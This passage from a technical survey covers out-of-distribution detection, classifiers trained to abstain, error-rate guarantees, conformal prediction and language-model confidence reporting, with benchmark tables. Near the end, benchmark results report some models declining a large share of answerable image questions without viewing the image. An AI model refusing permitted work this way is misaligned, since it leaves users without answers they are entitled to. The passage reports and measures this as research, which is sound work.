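The method assumes that future unfamiliar inputs will differ from the training data in the same ways as the chosen outliers. Hein and colleagues tested a version that replaces outside images with noise, searching around each noise image for the variation that made the network most confident. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this raised the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images from 0.83 to 1.00 when the unfamiliar images were noise, and from 0.85 to 0.98 when they were house numbers. The AUROC stayed at about 0.85 for CIFAR-100, whose photographs show similar objects in similar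 settings, so the training did not help the network detect new kinds of animal or vehicle.

A classifier can also be trained with outliers as examples of an extra "unknown" class. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. The network labelled bottles and cans as unknown because they resemble cups, but it did not label hamsters and mice as unknown, because they are closer to porcupines.

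Outlier exposure can also make a network too cautious about familiar classes. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, it reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images that showed the known classes under changed conditions. The method may therefore do more harm than good when a classifier will see altered images of known classes, such as blurred apes, more often than unfamiliar classes, such as meerkats.

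### How OpenOOD tests the methods

Early papers used different data sets and sometimes adjusted their methods on the test images, so their results were hard to compare. OpenOOD is a shared benchmark with fixed data and software. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to ImageNet and tested about 40 methods. In this version, the unfamiliar images used to adjust settings share no classes with the test images, and neither do the outliers used in training.

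The benchmark divides unfamiliar images into near and far. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, near images show other objects, such as apples or bottles, while far images show digits, textures or scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for a clear division by content, so the researchers classed its test sets as near or far by how difficult they were for detectors. The near sets are SSB-hard, which contains 980 other classes from a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, which its creators checked by hand. The far sets include plants, textures and a broad mixture of other images.

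The table gives AUROCs for separating familiar from unfamiliar images:

| Score | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax score | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Largest logit | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
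| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ViM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the training images, which reduces the influence of features that vary in every class. This substantially improves the Mahalanobis method on near ImageNet images, where it is otherwise close to chance. On far ImageNet images, most of the alternatives clearly beat the baseline, the top softmax score. On near images, the best improvement in the table is one percentage point, and nearest neighbours and ViM do worse than the baseline. OpenMax follows the same pattern, scoring 0.75 on near images and 0.89 on far ones.

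Outlier exposure worked best when its training outliers resembled the unfamiliar test images. On CIFAR-100, it reached 0.88 on near images, compared with 0.80 for the top softmax score, but its outliers were similar to one of the two near test sets. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, it gained 1.5 points on near images and lost 1.1 on far ones.

Zhang and colleagues also added blurred, restyled and newly collected photographs of known classes to the set of familiar inputs. Near AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than ten points for most methods, and from 0.76 to 0.61 for the top softmax score. The detectors were reacting to changes in style as well as to new classes.

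### Larger networks and harder images

A more accurate classifier is not necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same design but different training. No detector was best for every network. On average, detection improved as accuracy rose to 76%, the level the original training method achieves, then declined slightly as newer methods raised accuracy further. Some of those methods compress the feature vectors, which makes the vectors of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

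Pretraining on very large image collections helps more. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabelled images, beat an ordinary classifier in all their comparisons once they had trained a final layer on ImageNet. Results on familiar benchmarks are now often good, but they depend heavily on the test images. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones got through. These are the best results for EVA02-L, a large pretrained network that classifies 91.5% of familiar images correctly:

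| Unfamiliar images | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, a broad mixture | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Each figure comes from whichever of 21 detectors did best on that set. An engineer has to choose a detector before seeing the unfamiliar inputs, so these figures are optimistic.

Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, which the original annotators had labelled as an electric ray. Three annotators confirmed what the images showed, using image searches and descriptions from a language model. Because the images come from the same collection as the familiar ones, a detector cannot rely on differences in photographic style to tell them apart. They are also unusually hard, because a human checker had already mistaken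 each one for a known class. A detector would probably fail less often on typical unfamiliar images.

The same study tested vision-language models, which learn from captioned images to turn a picture and a matching phrase into similar vectors. Such a model can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the known classes. It can also compare the image with a list of other names, called negative labels:

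score = sum of exp(similarity ÷ τ) over known names ÷ the same sum over known and negative names

Here τ is a small constant. A low score means the image fits the negative labels better than the known names. If the known names are "ape" and "bear" and the negative labels include "meerkat", a photograph of a meerkat should get a low score, even though the softmax over the two known classes might give one of them a high probability.

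The choice of negative labels made a large difference. With the best scores that used no negative labels, eight models accepted an average of 78% of Fi-ImageNet-1k images. The average was 75% with words chosen from a dictionary for being unlike the known classes, and 59% when a language model listed close relatives of each class. It fell to 14% when Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects. The models' vectors therefore contained most of the information needed, but using it required knowing which objects might appear.

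### What familiar data cannot reveal

Theoretical results also show this dependence on the unfamiliar inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that, under several broad conditions, no method that learns only from familiar data can approach the lowest possible error for every distribution of unfamiliar inputs. One such condition is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Guarantees are possible under narrower assumptions, such as no overlap, a finite number of possible inputs and a sufficiently flexible model.

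A one-dimensional case, which extends an example from Li and colleagues, shows that the best detector depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best detector ranks inputs by how much more likely they are under the second curve than under the first, so it flags high values, and its AUROC is 0.92. If the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, the same detector would have an AUROC of 0.08, although the familiar data would be identical. A detector that flags values far from 0 in either direction gets 0.86 in both cases. It is a sensible choice for someone who does not know which case applies, but in each case the best detector for that case does better.

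The example also shows why a very accurate model of the familiar data may not help. Such a model gives the probability of an input among familiar images, but the best detector also needs the input's probability among unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues fitted bell curves to the feature vectors of an ImageNet classifier and found that detection improved steadily as they deliberately made the fit worse.

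### Are the detectors answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that improving these scores would not be enough, because neither kind establishes whether an input came from the training distribution. A distance score measures whether the input has unusual features, and a confidence score measures whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. If the network in the two-feature example had never learned the second feature, the distant input would have the same representation as the ape at (3, 0), and no calculation on the network's features or logits could separate them.

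This can happen because training rewards only features that distinguish the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it images of dogs. The network could tell cats from trucks without features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the feature vectors for cats and dogs overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dog images from the familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.54.

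High confidence can be similarly misleading. An ImageNet classifier was as confident on striped textures as on familiar photographs, and the softmax and logit scores distinguished the two at about chance. Low confidence is also an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity, because many genuine ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes the network unsure of the label. The AUROC for separating those photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6. More training data does not solve this. An ensemble's members agree more as they learn from a larger number of familiar examples, so their disagreement becomes a weaker sign that an input is unfamiliar.

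To find out how much information the features hold, the researchers trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images. It still could not separate them fully, and an error of more than 5% remained for the largest DINOv2 network. They call this error irreducible, but a non-linear classifier might do better on the same features. They also used the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful feature directions. This improved the Mahalanobis score by more than ten points on average, but directions chosen for one unfamiliar data set could make detection worse on another.

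*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) raises a related doubt about detectors that learn from unfamiliar examples how to combine several scores. Researchers usually check such a detector on new images from the same unfamiliar data set, so it can succeed by recognising that data set. The paper tests on data sets the detector has never seen, and reports that the usual check inflates the measured gain.

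### The case for keeping the test

Defenders of distance-based detection can accept that a small distance does not prove an input is familiar and still treat a large distance as grounds for a warning. EVA02-L's detector rejected almost 99% of plant images while accepting 95% of familiar ones. A detector that misses some unfamiliar inputs is still useful, provided that nobody treats the absence of a warning as proof that an input is familiar.

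A warning of this kind matters most when the classifier fails badly on unfamiliar inputs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) describes a classifier that judges whether recordings of the brain's electrical activity are normal, and whose accuracy fell almost to chance on unfamiliar recordings. The top softmax score did not separate these recordings well from familiar ones, but methods that modelled the familiar data did, and they were a useful safeguard. Li and colleagues' objection to such models is therefore a reason to test them on each application rather than rule them out.

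Some apparent failures also come from the tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 0.33 on scanned documents to a benchmark setup error. The "unfamiliar" class, memos, had been in the training data, so the detector was right to treat it as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.91. Li and colleagues also report a debatable case, in which a language model accepted more than 95% of sentence pairs from a second data set. That data set has the same task and the same three answers, so many of the accepted predictions may have been right.

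Balachandran does not consider the corrected result a rebuttal. Across 19 clean tests, a classifier trained with labelled unfamiliar examples separated them from familiar ones with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector trained only on familiar data matched it. The network usually contained the information needed to separate them, as the vision-language models did, but the detectors failed to locate it.

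The disagreement is therefore largely about which unfamiliar inputs a system will receive. A familiarity test takes little compute and catches many of the house numbers or blank frames that a classifier of animal photographs may receive, but it adds little if the classifier is more likely to receive animals that resemble the known ones. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) likewise found that using a familiarity score alongside the top softmax score helped substantially with far inputs and only marginally with near ones.

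## Training a classifier to abstain, with a limit on its error rate

Engineers usually train a classifier to answer every input, then add a confidence threshold or a familiarity test. They can instead train the classifier to abstain, so that it learns which inputs to answer while it learns to answer them.

Setting a limit on the error rate is useful partly because many users want a specific error rate on the answers they receive. Chow's rule requires a penalty for abstaining, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that this penalty is often hard to set, for example when an autopilot hands control back to a driver. A hospital may find it easier to require that at most 1% of accepted answers be wrong.

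The other argument for training a classifier to abstain is that its capacity is limited. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) compares the problem to an exam with ten questions, one on each course topic, where students can choose any five to answer. A student who studies only the five easiest topics should do better than one who studies all ten. Likewise, a network that will classify only 70% of its inputs might do better if it did not have to learn the other 30%.

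### SelectiveNet

In SelectiveNet, a shared set of layers computes a feature vector and passes it to three small output networks, called heads. The prediction head outputs class probabilities. The selection head outputs a number g between 0 and 1, which should be high on inputs the network ought to answer. The auxiliary head also predicts the class, but is used only during training.

The engineer chooses a target coverage c in advance. Training then minimises

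selective loss = sum of (loss × g) ÷ sum of g + λ × max(0, c − average g)²

The first term is the average loss, with each image weighted by g, so the network can reduce it by lowering g on hard images. Without the second term, it could do very well by accepting only a handful of easy ones. The penalty applies once the average g falls below the target, and Geifman and El-Yaniv set its weight λ to 32. Suppose the target is 0.75 and four images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6:

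| Images accepted | Average loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The three easiest | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| The two easiest | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2.10 |

The full training loss is the average of this selective loss and the auxiliary head's ordinary loss, which counts every image equally. Without the auxiliary head, the network would start to ignore some images before it had learned useful features, and might ignore the wrong ones.

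The penalty controls coverage only on the training images. A SelectiveNet trained for 70% coverage on CIFAR-10 answered 77% of the test images. An ordinary network with a softmax threshold chosen on the training images for the same target answered 60%. Engineers can correct this by choosing the threshold on separate images, which need no labels. For 70% coverage, 30% of these images should score below the threshold. With 5,000 images, coverage will be within two percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

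The evidence that a network should specialise in one level of coverage is mixed. When Geifman and El-Yaniv plotted the feature vectors, the rejected images of different classes overlapped heavily, as one would expect if the network had used little of its capacity to separate them. But a network trained for 90% coverage had an error rate of 0.79% when they adjusted its threshold to 80% coverage, compared with 0.86% for a network trained for 80%. This gap is within the experimental noise, so specialising had no clear effect here.

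### Deep Gamblers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, proposed a loss that needs no target coverage. They treat classification as a horse race in which the network divides a stake of 1 between bets on the classes and a reserve. A bet of b on the right class pays back o × b, where o is a payoff the engineer chooses. The network keeps its reserve r and loses its other bets. Training minimises

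loss = −log(o × b + r)

With a payoff of 1 and no reserve, this is the ordinary training loss. The reserve is useful only if the payoff is between 1 and the number of classes, because below 1 even a correct bet loses money, and above the number of classes an equal bet on every class earns more than the reserve.

Take a classifier with two classes and a payoff of 1.5. If an image has a 90% chance of showing an ape, the best strategy is to bet 0.7 on "ape" and keep 0.3, which leaves 1.35 if the bet is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. At 70%, the best bet is only 0.1, and below two thirds the network should keep everything. If p is the probability of the likelier class, the best reserve whenever a bet is worthwhile is

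r = o × (1 − p) ÷ (o − 1)

After training, the system abstains when the reserve is above a threshold, and one network can work at every level of coverage. But with an ideal network, the reserve in this example would rank inputs exactly as p does. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one can calculate the best reserve from the class probabilities without training, but they argue that their loss helps mainly by making the network learn better features.

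Small payoffs can make training fail. On CIFAR-10, networks with payoffs below 6.3 learned to abstain on everything unless the researchers first trained them with the ordinary loss for 100 passes through the data. The best payoff was 2.2.

Here are the error rates on accepted CIFAR-10 images:

| Coverage | Top softmax score | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% |
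| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 3.49% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% |

At 80% coverage of the 10,000 test images, these rates correspond to about 84, 69 and 53 errors. At 70% coverage, Deep Gamblers no longer did better than the top softmax score. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) also used an extra class for abstention, but included the network's own predictions in the training. Its error rate was 1.93% at 90% coverage.

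### A better classifier or a better warning

Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training (6.05% error) both made fewer errors than the ordinary network even when every system answered every input. Comparing whole systems therefore cannot show how much of the gain comes from better predicting which answers are wrong. Measuring that requires comparing the learned selection score with the ordinary class scores from the same trained network.

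Leo Feng and colleagues (2023) made this comparison and found that ranking inputs by the class scores was significantly better than using the learned selection mechanism, at every coverage and on every dataset they tested. An engineer could train a network with one of these methods, then ignore its selection score and rank inputs by the class scores instead. *COVER* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites Feng and colleagues' paper as showing that the gains of SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers came mainly from a better-trained classifier. Feng and colleagues improved the results further by adding a term to the training loss based on entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes.

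The results are less clear-cut in a later benchmark, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024). On one dataset, with a target coverage of 90%, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 11.4% with its own selection score and 10.4% with the top softmax score from the same network. An ordinary network with the top softmax score had an error rate of 10.3%. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.4 points, so these differences don't mean much, but they give no reason to prefer the selection head. Deep Gamblers had a much higher error rate of 22.0%.

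Feng and colleagues' result undermines the learned selection score more than the exam argument. Training with an option to abstain may still produce a better classifier, in which case the best sign of a likely error is the classifier's ordinary output.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Neither of these training methods guarantees an error rate on new inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method does, and it works with any finished classifier and any confidence score. The engineer needs labelled validation examples that played no part in training. For a given threshold, suppose the system accepts n of them and gets k wrong. The upper limit on the true error rate is the value b that solves

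sum over j from 0 to k of (n choose j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true rate is b, and δ is the chance of failure the user will tolerate. With 10 errors in 1,000 accepted cases, the observed rate is 1%. If the true rate were 1.7%, the chance of 10 or fewer errors would be about 5%, so 1.7% is the 95% upper limit. Small samples give looser limits, and a 95% limit of 1% requires at least 299 accepted cases even if none of them are errors.

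This calculation assumes that the engineer chose the threshold before looking at the results. An engineer who tries ten thresholds and keeps the best has ten chances to be misled by a lucky sample. If each limit had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 40%. The engineer can correct for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds tried. With ten thresholds, each limit then has at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and the limit for 10 errors in 1,000 rises from 1.7% to about 2.1%.

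Geifman and El-Yaniv keep the correction small by using a binary search. They sort the validation examples by confidence and test a threshold in the middle. If the upper limit is below the target, they try a looser threshold next; otherwise, they try a stricter one. With 5,000 examples, the search takes 13 tests.

They allowed a failure probability of 0.1% and measured coverage on separate test images, using the top softmax score:

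| Limit on error rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | not reported | not reported |
| 2% | 85% | 21% | 26% |
| 5% | 96% | 45% | 49% |
| 10% | not needed | 60% | 65% |

The error rate on the test images stayed below the limit in every case. The guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the confidence score, but a poor score reduces coverage because the system has to reject many correct answers along with the wrong ones. With a poor score, there may also be no threshold that meets the target.

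### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee. Instead of choosing between one answer and none, the system returns a set of labels that is likely to include the right one. In a common version, the engineer chooses an allowed miss rate α and proceeds as follows:

1. For each of n labelled examples kept out of training, subtract the probability the network gave the right class from 1.
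2. Sort the results from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For each new input, return every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 examples and a miss rate of 10%, q is the 90th number in the list. If q is 0.85, the system returns every class with a probability of at least 0.15. An image with probabilities of 0.88 for "ape" and 0.12 for "bear" gets only the label "ape", while one with 0.60 and 0.40 gets both labels.

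If the new input comes from the same distribution as the 99 examples, its number is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the combined list. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the set contains the right label. This argument holds even if the network's probabilities are badly wrong, although the sets will then be larger.

The 90% is an average over all inputs and over the sets of examples the engineer might have drawn. One set of 99 examples might give 87% in use and another 93%. More importantly, the guarantee does not hold separately for the inputs that receive a single label. Suppose the two-class system processes 1,000 images and gives 800 of them one label and the other 200 both. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so all 100 permitted misses can fall among the 800. A user who treats a single label as an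 answer and two labels as an abstention would then see an error rate of 12.5% on the answers, although the guarantee holds exactly. To limit that error rate, the engineer could apply the binomial formula to the single-label predictions on fresh validation examples.

### When the inputs change

Both guarantees require new inputs to come from the same distribution as the validation examples. Suppose a classifier answers 80% of its inputs with an error rate of 1%. Then 5% of the inputs start to come from classes it has never seen, and it accepts 40% of those. Out of 10,000 inputs, it now accepts 7,600 familiar ones, with 76 errors, and 200 unfamiliar ones, all of them wrong. The error rate has risen to 3.5%, but an engineer could not tell this from the original calculation. Adding more validation examples from the original distribution would only make the 1% estimate more precise.

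Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap between selective classifiers and an ideal ranking to distribution shift, ambiguous inputs, a model too simple for the task, errors in ranking and random variation in small samples. More validation data reduces only the random variation. For distribution shift, they suggest adapting the classifier to the new conditions or giving more weight to the examples that resemble them. Both require some knowledge of what the new inputs look like. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) proposes a single framework for rejecting both errors on familiar inputs and errors caused by changes in the inputs or labels.

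The binomial formula also assumes that the validation cases are independent. Ten thousand frames from one drive, or recordings from one patient, carry much less information than the same number of independent cases.

### Sleep staging at a 5% error rate

Song and colleagues faced this problem with recordings of the brain's electrical activity during sleep. Sleep staging assigns each 30-second stretch to one of five stages: awake, REM, or the non-REM stages N1, N2 and N3. Human scorers agree about 83% of the time. Song and colleagues' network was right on 76% of 42,308 stretches from 20 people, and they wanted it to answer as many as possible with an error rate of at most 5%.

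A logistic regression predicted the network's errors from 37 numbers describing the network's output, the output of a second classifier that uses hand-designed measurements of the signal, and the disagreement between the two. The answers still came from the network. A further step adjusted the regression to maximise coverage at the 5% target instead of predicting errors equally well everywhere.

| Confidence score | Coverage | Error rate on accepted stretches |
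|---|---|---|
| Top softmax score | 31.5% | 3.9% |
| Error model, network's output only | 36.2% | 3.6% |
| Error model, both classifiers | 48.8% | 4.2% |
| The same after adjustment | 50.4% | 4.5% |

The top softmax score let through 1,467 errors, compared with 867 for the error model with both classifiers, when each accepted the same number of stretches from each person. Most of the improvement came from the second classifier, which adds information that the network's output lacks. The benefit of the final adjustment is less certain. The 95% interval for its gain in coverage runs from −3.7 to 7.3 percentage points, although a second analysis of the same people gave 0.5 to 2.5.

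These measured error rates are not guaranteed. In each test, the researchers chose the threshold on recordings from four people. The recordings contain thousands of stretches, but stretches from the same person tend to resemble each other. When Song and colleagues calculated a conservative upper limit on the error rate by counting people instead of stretches, the limit was 100%.

The average also hid a serious weakness on N1. After the final adjustment, the system accepted 288 stretches that were really N1 and labelled only 19 of them correctly. Fewer than 5% of all accepted answers were wrong, but a clinician who trusted them for that reason would be misled about almost all of these N1 stretches.

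### Groups hidden in the average

The same thing can happen to groups of people. Suppose 40 of 1,000 accepted cases come from one group of patients, and that group accounts for 6 of the 10 errors. The overall error rate is 1%, but it is 15% in this group and 0.4% among everyone else. With only 40 cases, the 95% upper limit on the group's error rate is about 27%.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstention can widen such gaps. They used five datasets in which networks tend to rely on a misleading cue. In one, the network must detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

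Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the networks abstained more. On MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell. The more confident the network was about people in that group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On the other three datasets, including the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

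To explain this, Jones and colleagues define an answer's margin as its confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. A threshold removes the answers with margins near zero. Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean is 1, a threshold of 1 raises accuracy from 84% to 96%. If the mean is −0.25, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%, because more of the confident answers are wrong than right. For similarly shaped symmetric distributions, abstention raises accuracy in groups where it starts above 50% and lowers it where it starts below.

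A stricter threshold therefore does not fix a classifier that fails on a particular group. Jones and colleagues had more success with a training method that aims for similar accuracy in every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy in all the groups. The method requires a group label for each training example, which developers often lack.

### Abstaining on purpose

Abstention can also harm people even when every accepted answer is right, because people may face delays or get no service when the system declines their cases. Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate a model's confidence to deny service or hide errors while its accuracy stays high. For example, a lender could train a credit model to give artificially low confidence scores to applicants from one neighbourhood. The model would still correctly predict whether they would repay, but the system would abstain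 on their applications, and the lender could blame the model's uncertainty.

Rabanser proposes auditing the model's calibration on a reference dataset. Suppose 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.6. Half are genuinely uncertain and right 60% of the time, while the other half are for the targeted applicants and right 95% of the time. Overall accuracy is 77.5%, so the model is underconfident by 17.5 percentage points. A model could also be underconfident by accident, so a gap like this is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove intent.

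The lender might refuse to show the model to an auditor, or show a different one. The audit therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove that the calibration results came from a particular model without revealing the model. The reference dataset also has to include enough people like those the lender has targeted, or their artificially low scores will barely affect the result.

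## Asking a language model how sure it is

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A vision-language model also accepts images, so it can label a photograph or answer a question about one. A user can ask either kind of model how likely its answer is to be right.

The main argument for asking a language model about its confidence is that it can give the reason for its doubt. A score of 0.6 for a photograph of an animal doesn't show whether leaves hide the animal or the picture is out of focus. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram. A good reply would ask for the dog's weight, but comparing a score with a threshold wouldn't reveal that the weight is missing.

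A report can also separate sources of doubt. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a vision-language model to state one confidence for what it sees and another for its reasoning, then combines them:

overall confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning ÷ (visual + reasoning)

If the visual confidence is 0.4 and the reasoning confidence is 0.9, the combined confidence is 0.55, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.65. The low visual score also suggests that a clearer picture would help.

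### Four ways to get a confidence score

Suppose a vision-language model receives a photograph of an animal half hidden by leaves and has to choose between (A) ape and (B) bear. It answers A. An engineer could get a confidence score in four ways, shown here with invented results:

| Method | What the engineer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Reads the probability of "A" as the next token | 0.85 |
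| Probability of "true" | Shows the model its answer, asks if it is true or false, and reads the probability of "true" | 0.70 |
| Stated confidence | Asks for a percentage and a reason | "90%, but leaves hide the head" |
| Agreement | Has the model describe the picture and answer, ten times | 7 of 10 answers are "ape" |

The token probability is a softmax score over possible next tokens, and it takes no extra computation. It is harder to use when the model can word its answer freely. If "ape" gets 0.4, "gorilla" 0.3 and "primate" 0.2, the highest probability is only 0.4, although the three answers, which all rule out a bear, total 0.9. Many companies also hide token probabilities from users.

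Getting the probability of "true" requires a second run, but the model evaluates each answer separately. If the photograph shows a meerkat, the model can therefore give "true" a low probability for both A and B.

Stated confidence works with any model that outputs text, and it is the only one of these methods that can include a reason. But the stated scores tend to be high. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which most scores were between 80 and 100, which gives an operator only a narrow range in which to set a threshold. It also cites evidence that stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human ratings.

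Measuring agreement among repeated answers doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but generating ten answers takes about ten times the computation of generating one. If the model outputs only a letter, repeated sampling gives only a rough estimate of the token probability. It can add information when the model writes a different description or line of reasoning each time. High agreement doesn't rule out an error, because the model may make the same mistake every time.

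### Early results

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

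The researchers also had models judge whether their own answers were true. Answers that the largest model gave a probability above 0.5 of being true were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. The probabilities were poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them helped on short questions, but helped less on long mathematics and programming answers.

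Training on human ratings made the token probabilities look badly calibrated, but temperature scaling largely corrected this on three tests.

Kadavath and colleagues then trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share of correct answers as the target. After training on trivia, the largest model predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia, but only 0.61 on story completion and 0.62 on school mathematics. Adding arithmetic, story completion and programming to the training data raised the AUROC on mathematics to 0.75. Like the failure predictors for robots and classifiers, these models worked best on the kinds of input they were trained on.

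### Questions that have no answer

AbstentionBench tests whether models abstain from answering, without asking them for a confidence score. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, unknown answers or missing details. The researchers made some of these by deleting the information needed to solve a mathematics or science problem and keeping only the final question. Abstaining includes saying "I don't know", asking for clarification and pointing out what is missing. Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

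Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2025 and earlier. Most struggled to abstain when they should, and increasing the size of one family of models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Instructions describing when to abstain helped without causing many more unnecessary abstentions.

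Several newer models abstain readily. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on questions about satellite images, including 12 questions without enough evidence for an answer, each asked three times. It also counted abstentions on answerable questions that required recognising something in an image:

| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained on answerable recognition questions | Share of those abstentions made without viewing an image |
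|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 | 4.2% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 4.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 5.0% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 of 36 | 29.7% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 38.8% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 of 36 | 42.9% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0.0% | none |

GPT-6 Astra never answered a question that lacked evidence, but it also declined more than a third of the answerable recognition questions. It declined nearly all of these without viewing an image, so those abstentions could not have depended on what the image showed. Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well on the unanswerable questions and rarely declined the answerable ones, although 12 questions are too few to rank the best models.

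*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight current models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, then replaced the right option with a wrong one. With the right option present, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing it raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. Some questions may have been too hard for the models in either form. Even so, abstention rates depended much more on the model than on whether a right answer was available.

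Vision-language models seem to handle missing evidence better than partial evidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three of these models on 2,079 questions. With ordinary prompts they rarely abstained, and simple confidence scores were a better guide to when they should. The models did abstain when the image or text was absent, but they attempted to answer when the evidence was degraded or contradictory.

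The wording and images in a test can make abstaining too easy. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points out that asking a model whether a question is answerable differs from testing whether it abstains unprompted. It also describes a benchmark that made questions unanswerable by blanking out table cells. A detector given only the images could identify the unanswerable cases with over 99% accuracy. The paper's own test uses unedited photographs.

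### Why guessing pays

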